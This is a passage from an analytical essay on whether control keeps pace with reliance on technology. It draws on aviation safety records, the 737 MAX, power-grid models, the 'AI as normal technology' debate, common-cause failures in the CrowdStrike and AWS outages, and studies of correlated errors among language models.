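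In the clinic example, a working fallback would keep most of the computer's benefit and avoid the worst event. If staff practised on paper often enough, an outage would harm only the original 10 patients per clinic. A failure of the shared system would then harm 10,000 people, as many as an ordinary year on paper, and the average would fall to 1,000 a year. The clinics would have to pay for practice every year but would need it only about once a decade. After nine years without a failure, a manager looking for savings would see only the cost. Geer accepts that keeping such skills "will not be justified by any balance sheet".

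## The argument that improving control keeps risk steady

Whether risk rises with reliance depends partly on what people do after a failure. Geer expects them to fix the immediate fault and then depend on the system more during the period without failures that follows. Defenders of the constant-risk view expect them to learn enough from each failure to offset the risk added by growing reliance.

The argument assumes that people notice when a system fails, that investigators find out why, that the fix reaches every other system with the same weakness, and that all of this happens faster than reliance grows.

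A safety fix at one organization doesn't automatically reach others. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government then set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots and controllers report near misses so that others can learn from them.

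A simple model shows how learning from failures could hold risk constant. Let F be the number of serious failures a year, and let reliance grow at a rate n. Suppose the lessons from each failure cut the failure rate of every system by a small fraction k. Then F failures cut the rate by about kF a year, and

growth of F = n − kF

When failures are few, people learn too little to offset the growth, so the total rises. When failures are many, people learn more than enough and the total falls. In both cases it settles at

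F = n / k

If reliance grows by 7 percent a year and each failure lowers the failure rate by 0.35 percent, the total settles at 20 failures a year, even though nobody aimed for that number. The total settles at 40 if reliance grows twice as fast, or at 10 if investigators learn twice as much from each failure.

The model depends on old lessons still applying to new systems. It also leaves out q, the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe. Nobody can learn from experience about a kind of failure that has never happened.

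### The aviation record

Commercial aviation provides the strongest evidence for the control argument, because airlines cannot hide a fatal crash and the records go back more than fifty years. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death per passenger boarding in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024).

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
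| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, or by nearly 8 percent a year. Over roughly the same time, passenger numbers rose about 14-fold, from around 310 million in 1970 to around 4.5 billion in 2019. Total deaths fell because the risk fell by a larger factor than passenger numbers rose. More than 2,000 people died in airline accidents in 1972, the worst year. Between 2021 and 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted an average of 198 deaths on board a year. The two counts don't cover exactly the same flights, but that could not explain a tenfold difference.

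The newest figures, for 2025, show more fatal airline accidents than usual, but the increase could be due to chance. Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, and eight were fatal, compared with an average of six over five years. If the true average is six a year, eight or more would occur by chance about one year in four. The accidents killed 394 people on board. Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026) gives a total of 429 deaths, the highest since 2018, which includes people who were not on the airliners. Deaths vary even more than accidents, and two crashes, in India and in Washington, caused 77 percent of the deaths on board.

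Five-year averages are more reliable. IATA reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, which means the accident rate fell by about 5 percent a year. Flights increased by about 2 percent in 2025, so control still seems to be improving faster than traffic is growing.

The rate for all accidents, fatal or not, was slightly higher in 2025 than its five-year average. Inflation may be part of the reason. Damage above $1 million can make an event count as an accident, and IATA has not adjusted that threshold since 2005, so the count now includes events whose damage would once have cost less than that.

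Even in aviation, the premise that investigators find causes is only partly true. IATA found that countries had completed 63 percent of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest completion rate, 19 percent, and the highest accident rate. But completing reports is evidently not enough to prevent further accidents, since the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, had the highest completion rate, 81 percent, and the second-highest accident rate over five years. Its jets did better than the world average, and its high rate came from a few turboprop accidents.

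Aviation also differs from computing in that an aircraft holds a few hundred people, and when one crashes the others keep flying. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. Aviation is therefore good evidence that people can lower a failure rate for decades while use grows, but it provides almost no evidence about q.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how learning can come too late. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA, which had to approve the aircraft, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing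 employees.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. Investigators suspected the cause within days, and Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157.

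Within days, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Before the grounding, the MAX had made roughly half a million flights, so its fatal accident rate was about 20 times the recent world average. This was hard to see in the rate for aviation as a whole, because the MAX made only a small share of all flights.

The case counts against the idea that control improves automatically. People noticed the failure and found the probable cause quickly, but the second crash happened before the fix was ready. The FAA had the power to stop the flights after the first crash and judged that it didn't need to. But when it did use that power, every operator in the country had to obey.

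### High-reliability organisations and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They observed air traffic control centres, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organisations.

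The Berkeley group found that authority on the carriers depended on the situation. In routine work, sailors followed rank. During fast flight operations, the people with the most relevant knowledge made decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Several people monitored the same information so that they could catch each other's mistakes, and crews trained constantly. These organisations also rewarded people for reporting errors. In a story often repeated in this literature, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

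In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas against the history of US nuclear weapons. He expected nuclear command to fit them well because it had ample money, strict discipline and leaders who made safety a high priority. But he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory of normal accidents better.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it sounded the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

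In another case, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its missile warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could check whether the base still existed if commanders lost contact with it. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders could have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, which would have looked like the start of an attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered this.

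Sagan also questioned whether such organisations learn well. Officers had careers to protect, units kept secrets from one another, and reviews tended to blame the lowest-ranking person involved. These problems weaken the premise that investigators find the true cause.

La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could guarantee safety, only that some organisations did far better than theory predicted. That describes their work fairly, but the claim is too modest to support the constant-risk view. The lack of an accidental nuclear war is also weak evidence for either side, as any short record without accidents would be. A carrier crew can learn from its mistakes because it lands aircraft every day, while a nuclear force can only rehearse for nuclear war.

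### When people use up the safety they gain

The aviation record is consistent with control improving faster than reliance grows, so that risk falls. Risk could instead stay constant if people use improvements in safety to do something else that brings risk back to a level they tolerate.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this risk homeostasis. In *Target Risk* (1994), he compared people to thermostats. Each person has a level of risk that seems worth accepting, given what they gain and lose by being careful or careless. If better brakes make a driver feel safer than that, the driver goes faster or follows more closely until the risk feels right again. On this theory, safety devices change how people behave but not how many die per hour on the road. That rate changes lastingly only when something changes the level of risk people accept, such as a reward for driving without accidents.

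Some evidence supports Wilde. In Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes braked harder and took corners more sharply. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, road deaths fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years.

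The evidence against a full return to the old level is stronger. When many US states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws in the late 1970s, deaths among riders rose, although the theory predicts that riders without helmets would slow down enough to compensate. Road deaths in the United States fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 11 in 2019. Wilde could answer that Americans had come to tolerate less risk. But critics such as the traffic researcher Leonard Evans object that the theory can't be refuted if the target level of risk can change to fit any result.

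People probably offset part of some safety gains by taking more risks, and little or none of others. Even partial offsetting makes it harder to keep risk constant. If users offset 30 percent of each improvement, engineers must make improvements worth 10 percent a year for the failure rate to fall by 7 percent.

### Power grids that settle near their limit

Organisations can pull risk back without anyone choosing a target. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and colleagues showed how in a computer model of a power grid that they developed from around 2000. It simulates one day at a time, for many years:

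1. Average demand rises very slightly, by about 2 percent a year, with random variation from day to day.
2. A few lines fail at random.
3. The model recalculates how power flows through the remaining lines. Lines that reach their limit may fail too, which pushes more power onto others, until no more lines fail.
4. If customers lost power, engineers slightly increase the capacity of the lines involved. They also add power plants when spare generation runs low.

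A grid that starts with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts, so engineers upgrade it little and demand catches up, while engineers soon upgrade a grid that starts overloaded because it has many blackouts. Both end up at about the same loading, close to the point where a small fault can spread across much of the network. This is the balance in F = n / k, except that the failures come in all sizes.

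In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Vickie Lynch tested ways to make the simulated grid safer. In one test, operators could prevent overloaded lines from failing as long as only a few were overloaded at once. Small blackouts became rarer, as intended, but large ones became more frequent. Small blackouts had been prompting upgrades. With fewer upgrades, the same lines carried more load until an overload was too large for the operators to stop.

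In *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2018), Po, Yeung and colleagues got a similar balance from simpler rules. At each step, one customer's demand rises, any overloaded lines break, and engineers rebuild each broken line to carry the current that broke it plus a fixed margin. The number of lines lost in a blackout followed a power law with the same exponent whether the margin was 1 percent or 320 percent. But the researchers always set the margin equal to the size of each jump in demand, so a larger margin never gave the grid more time before demand caught up. The result therefore doesn't show that spare capacity is useless.

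More usefully, Po and colleagues found that repairing lines only after they fail brings the grid to the critical point, and they suggest strengthening lines before they fail. They also found that the average loading of the lines rises between large blackouts, so an operator who measures it could see danger growing even while the record of blackouts looks reassuring.

Utilities plan ahead, and most must be able to lose any single major component without a blackout, so both models probably exaggerate how much engineers wait for failures before acting. But the models are consistent with the North American record, in which large blackouts became no rarer over two decades even as equipment improved.

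Something similar may lie behind the recent plateau in data centre outages. Donnellan and colleagues note that both power grids and data centre operators now run much closer to capacity. They also say that companies spread work across several sites so that one can fail without stopping a service, but that this adds complexity and may introduce faults that nobody notices. If companies use gains in reliability to run higher loads and more complex systems, a steady outage rate would not show that the chance of a very large failure is also steady.

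### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that ordinary control can keep up with AI, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades and under human control. They present this as the median outcome they expect and don't give it a probability.

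They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. In their view, harm comes mainly from use, so the speed of adoption matters, and adoption is slow in safety-critical work. They examined about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

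Narayanan and Kapoor explain why hospitals are cautious about complex models by citing Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. The example only partly supports their argument, because hospitals were already using the tool before anyone caught the error.

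They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Because AI products change so fast, figures from 2024 are weak evidence about adoption in late 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI with ordinary engineering methods: audits, alarms that call in a person when needed, circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set limit, and access restricted to what a task requires. These methods fall between two extremes they reject. Training a model to behave well is unreliable, partly because the information available to the model often doesn't show whether a request is harmful. If a person must approve every action, the approval becomes a formality, or a less careful competitor wins. They point to self-driving cars, where the more cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise, which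 lost its licence, and Uber, which sold its self-driving unit. They believe safety caused much of Waymo's success, but four companies, including Tesla, are too few to establish that.

Since nobody can predict every harm, they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, stronger defences for infrastructure, and many suppliers and regulators instead of a few. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which they wrote after readers misunderstood the essay, extends the recommendation to slower and more diffuse harms and warns against "the false comfort of prediction".

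In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name several exceptions to their optimism. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years because people found it hard to trace harms to a product and regulators were slow. AI adoption might become too fast for regulators. A company might grow so large that one of its failures would be catastrophic, for example if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

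*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) qualifies this argument. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. The paper cites the early internet worms, when teenagers could take down major websites and "the attacker-defender balance was completely upset" for a while. Engineers restored the balance with safer software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. The paper predicts another difficult period, in which schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

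### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have been slow so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor were answering, he argues that AI's risks are different because new abilities emerge that even developers did not expect. This could justify governments stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions would gain a few months at most, since the techniques are widely known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. Their reply concerns which remedy works and doesn't show that the danger is ordinary. A gap of a few months also leaves little time to build resilience.

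The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to the assumed pace. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI systems will begin to improve themselves within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any argument about AI's limits irrelevant. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where the two groups compared their positions, the AI Futures Project again said it expects radical change within a decade. If it is right, the premise that fixes outpace growth fails first, because institutions would have months to do what took aviation decades. The history of past technologies can't settle the dispute, which is about whether AI will follow that history.

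*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that although AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they assume the resemblance unless specific evidence contradicts it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, which casts doubt on the premise that investigators can find the causes of its failures.

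A more sympathetic review in Jotwell, written for legal scholars, points out that the argument is no reason to delay laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

### Four conditions, tested on cloud computing and AI

The cases above suggest four conditions for control to keep up with reliance. Failures must be survivable, or nobody will be able to learn from them. Their causes must be clear enough to fix. People need time to make the fix before the next failure. And someone must have the authority to impose the fix on those who would rather not pay for it.

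| Condition | Aviation | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable failures | Yes | So far | So far, but disputed for future systems |
| Clear causes | Usually | Usually, but getting harder | Often not |
| Time to fix | Usually | Usually | Depends on adoption, and little against attackers |
| Authority to impose the fix | Strong | Strong within a provider, weak from outside | Strong in some sectors, weak over published models |

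Cloud outages, including the failures of late 2026, have been survivable, perhaps because customers still have fallbacks. Growing reliance can remove those fallbacks.

Providers can usually explain what went wrong, as Microsoft and Google did within weeks. But Donnellan and colleagues find that outages increasingly come from interactions among software, networks and outside suppliers, which makes root causes harder to establish and repeat failures more likely. A growing majority of operators that had an impactful outage also say better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, so they seem to have more trouble applying remedies than identifying them.

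Time is less of a problem because a provider can often patch its own servers within hours or days. But patches can introduce new faults, as the defective fix behind Microsoft's outage did.

A cloud provider has full authority over its own systems, but outsiders have little. No regulator can shut down a cloud the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, and doing so would itself stop every service that runs on it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial supervisors inspect the largest providers, but the supervisors issue recommendations rather than orders. Cloud computing therefore largely meets the conditions for reducing ordinary outages, but meets them less well for rare failures that cross company boundaries, because no single provider can see the whole cause or impose a complete fix.

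Some AI systems meet the conditions far better than others. An AI tool that does one job in a regulated sector can resemble an aircraft part. Investigators traced the sepsis tool's failure to a specific input, and a hospital can switch such a tool off. California could take away Cruise's permit. The control argument is fairly strong for systems like these, and slow adoption strengthens it.

Causes are much harder to find in large general-purpose models. A person could check the sepsis tool's list of inputs, but a language model has billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote individually. Outsiders also lack the access that crash investigators have. When Google claimed in May 2026 that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system, Kapoor and Narayanan objected, with three co-authors, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody could check the claim because the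 company had released neither the code nor the logs. Outsiders lacked this evidence even for a reported success, which a company has every reason to document well.

The time available to find faults depends on who is using the model. A hospital may take years to adopt one, but an attacker can use a new capability on the day it is released. Developers can correct a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and copies may be running on computers the developers don't know about.

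Authority is divided in the same way. Sector regulators can control what hospitals, airlines and car companies do with AI, but many fixes that would limit misuse are the responsibility of software makers, water companies, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA and thousands of local agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires all of them to act and that the US federal government is poor at coordinating this kind of work. They also acknowledge that, as of May 2026, the government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits.

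## Failures that strike many systems at once

A cloud provider can make each of its services more reliable and still lose dozens of them in the same minute. If the services share a part, a supplier or a design, a single fault in it can make them all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

In a cascade, such as a spreading blackout, one system's failure brings down the next. In a common-cause failure, no system harms another, and all of them would fail even without any connection between them. Barriers and spare capacity can stop a cascade, but they don't help a thousand separate machines that contain the same mistake. (A computer worm combines the two, because it spreads from machine to machine and can do so only where the machines share a flaw.)

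Nuclear engineers study common-cause failures closely because reactors depend on backup pumps and generators. Two pumps may share a design, an installer, a maintenance routine or a damp room, and any of these can disable both. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, keeps a database of such events with the Idaho National Laboratory. The database also includes parts that did not fail but would have if the reactor had needed them.

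### What a shared cause does to redundancy

Suppose three systems can each do a job, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each system's failures have a cause that disables all three. If p is the chance that one system fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is

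P = βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.0005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.0005

That is 5 in 10,000, about 500 times the figure for independent systems, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth system would cut the independent figure to one in 100 million, but the figure with the shared cause would stay at about 5 in 10,000.

This calculation is the simplest of several that engineers use. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, describes a model in which a common cause always disables every system in the group. Real causes sometimes disable only two systems out of three, so the model can overstate the danger.

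An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures share a cause. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals loses its record system on 1 percent of days, so that ten are working on paper on an average day. If the failures are independent, 40 hospitals will practically never be down on the same day. If 5 percent of each hospital's failures instead come from a supplier that they all use, the average is still ten, but on one day in 2,000, or about once every five and a half years, all 1,000 lose their records together. Expected harm would be the same in both cases if the harm at each hospital didn't depend on how many others were down. In practice, the shared failure would make the harm at each hospital worse, because ambulances would have no unaffected hospital to take patients to.

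### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Machines wear out at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. One remedy, which dates from the 1970s and is called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write versions of the program that can outvote one another. It delivers its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then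 ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program. They estimated that a million such cases, each an unusual event on the radar, would correspond to about 20 years of service.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

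The published counts also show roughly what voting would have achieved with three versions chosen at random:

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| Three versions, if they failed independently | 1 |
| Three versions, as they actually failed | 37 |

A test counts as failed here whenever two or more of the three versions are wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways. Redundancy still helped a great deal, since three versions together failed about a nineteenth as often as one. But if the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been 640-fold, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

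The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities failed together. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

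The experiment used one small task, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of outside experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

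### The argument against software monoculture

Independently written programs can share faults, and copies of the same program share all of them. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop. Microsoft Windows then made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States. They argued that a spare computer protects against random breakdowns but not against an attack on a flaw in Windows, because the spare has the same flaw. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because the next machine was very likely to be running the software they attacked. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of systems could limit such attacks.

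One reply was that computers are less alike than potatoes. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 paper, accepted this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, since computers with the same operating system have different firewalls, updates and antivirus programs. But Geer had already answered, in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), that machines don't have to be identical to fail together, as long as enough of them share one weakness, which people may not know about. His example was a set of flaws in network management equipment, which he traced to almost everyone using the same compiler for a complicated data format.

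Schneier also came to think that variety costs too much. One operating system locked down by experts can be safer than two maintained by less expert staff, and its maker can fix a flaw once for everybody. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines standardize their aircraft to save money, rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one of them. Regulators later grounded every 737 MAX at once, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

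Sharing one platform can lower each user's risk of failure while raising the risk that everyone fails at once. Suppose that everyone uses one platform, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that stops all its users. Splitting users between two platforms leaves fewer experts to maintain each one, so suppose each platform's chance rises to 2 percent. The average user's risk has doubled, but if the flaws are independent, the chance that everyone stops in the same year falls from 1 percent to 0.04 percent. Even if a tenth of the flaws are in code that both platforms use, that chance is only about 0.23 percent. A single company should therefore prefer the shared platform, while someone worried about a whole country losing its computers should probably prefer two.

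A second platform protects better against accidents such as faulty updates, which aren't designed to hit both platforms, than against deliberate attacks. In a 2004 debate with Geer, Microsoft's Scott Charney said that an attacker could simply write code for both Windows and Linux, and that only millions of different platforms would make a real difference, according to an audience member's notes (cdevers, 2004).

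Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defended a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but each copy is automatically varied, for instance by arranging its memory differently. This makes attacks harder, but any mistake in the program's logic remains in every copy.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. It updates the software with new versions and with small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one of these files to Windows computers, and they began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

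CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. Files of this type had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for more than four months because every file allowed any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a specific value there. The program tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows. The company's tests had also allowed any value in that field, and the software that checked files before release was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be there.

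CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it took neither precaution with these files.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. A supplier's share of all machines can therefore be a poor guide to how much a society relies on it.

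CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. More than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, ten days after the mistake, according to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

No computer infected another, so this was a common-cause failure with hardly any cascade. Macs and Linux machines kept working, as Geer would have expected. But the case also supports the argument for shared systems, because one company could remove the flaw for everybody. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of the affected machines and the company had noticed the crashes before the next stage, the same mistake would have hit about 85,000 computers.

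### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began with a shared fault and then cascaded. Late on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up the database's address in DNS, the internet's directory, and its entry there had become blank.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) explains how the disruption happened. For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates the directory, each in a separate zone.

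1. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use.
2. While it worked through its updates, a second copy installed a much newer list.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy then cleaned up by deleting outdated lists, including the one now in use.

All the addresses disappeared, and the automatic system could not repair the entry. The fault arose from how two of the redundant copies interacted.

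Engineers restored the directory by hand after just over two and a half hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost track of many of the physical machines it manages. So many machines tried to register again that their requests timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the system. A backlog of network settings then caused automatic health checks to reject working servers, which took more capacity out of service until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

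The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and the original fault accounted for less than a fifth of that time. Servers that were already running stayed up. But Converge Digest reports that the outage affected more than 75 AWS services, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

InfoQ (2025) reported that customers debated afterwards whether to spread their work over several regions or leave the public cloud. A second region would have helped many of them, since customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. It would not have helped some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, who could not log in anywhere in the world for an hour and a half because a defect made the service call a system in Virginia from every region.

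AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same part of the United States that disrupted services relying on it. Fixing the cause of one failure doesn't remove that reliance, so the next failure can disrupt those services again. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 also combined a shared defect with a cascade of failures.

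### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Language models have made code so cheap that programmers are experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The extra cost of writing ten versions of a program instead of one no longer matters much. How much reliability the extra versions add depends on whether they contain different mistakes. The same question arises when one model checks another, or when several companies use different models for the same decision.

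In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
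| Same wrong answer if models chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than they would by choosing at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. A regression on the Helm data implies that two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy share a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models.

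Buying AI models from two companies may provide less variety than it seems to. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The NRC similarly warns that reactor parts from different manufacturers don't necessarily have different designs.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as a mistake, which would make the most accurate models look the most alike. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for redundancy.

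But other studies have found similar patterns. Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. The models in all three studies are at least a year old. Today's models are more accurate, so if the pattern has continued, they may be more alike.

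Using one model to check another works less well when both make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Some graders overrated models from their own company by a larger margin.

An invented example shows how this can cancel out progress. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of questions wrong, its checker also gets half of those wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time. Then 3 percent of all answers are wrong and pass the check. Now suppose both models make half as many mistakes, but the checker gets 70 percent of the questions the model misses wrong, and when both are wrong, they agree 80 percent of the time. The share of wrong answers that pass is then 2.8 percent, almost the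 same as before.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models' ratings of résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. Not all of these rejections are shared errors, since employers who judged perfectly would all reject the same unsuitable applicants. But if the models misjudge an applicant, applying to more employers may not help much.

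### Shared suppliers and their regulators

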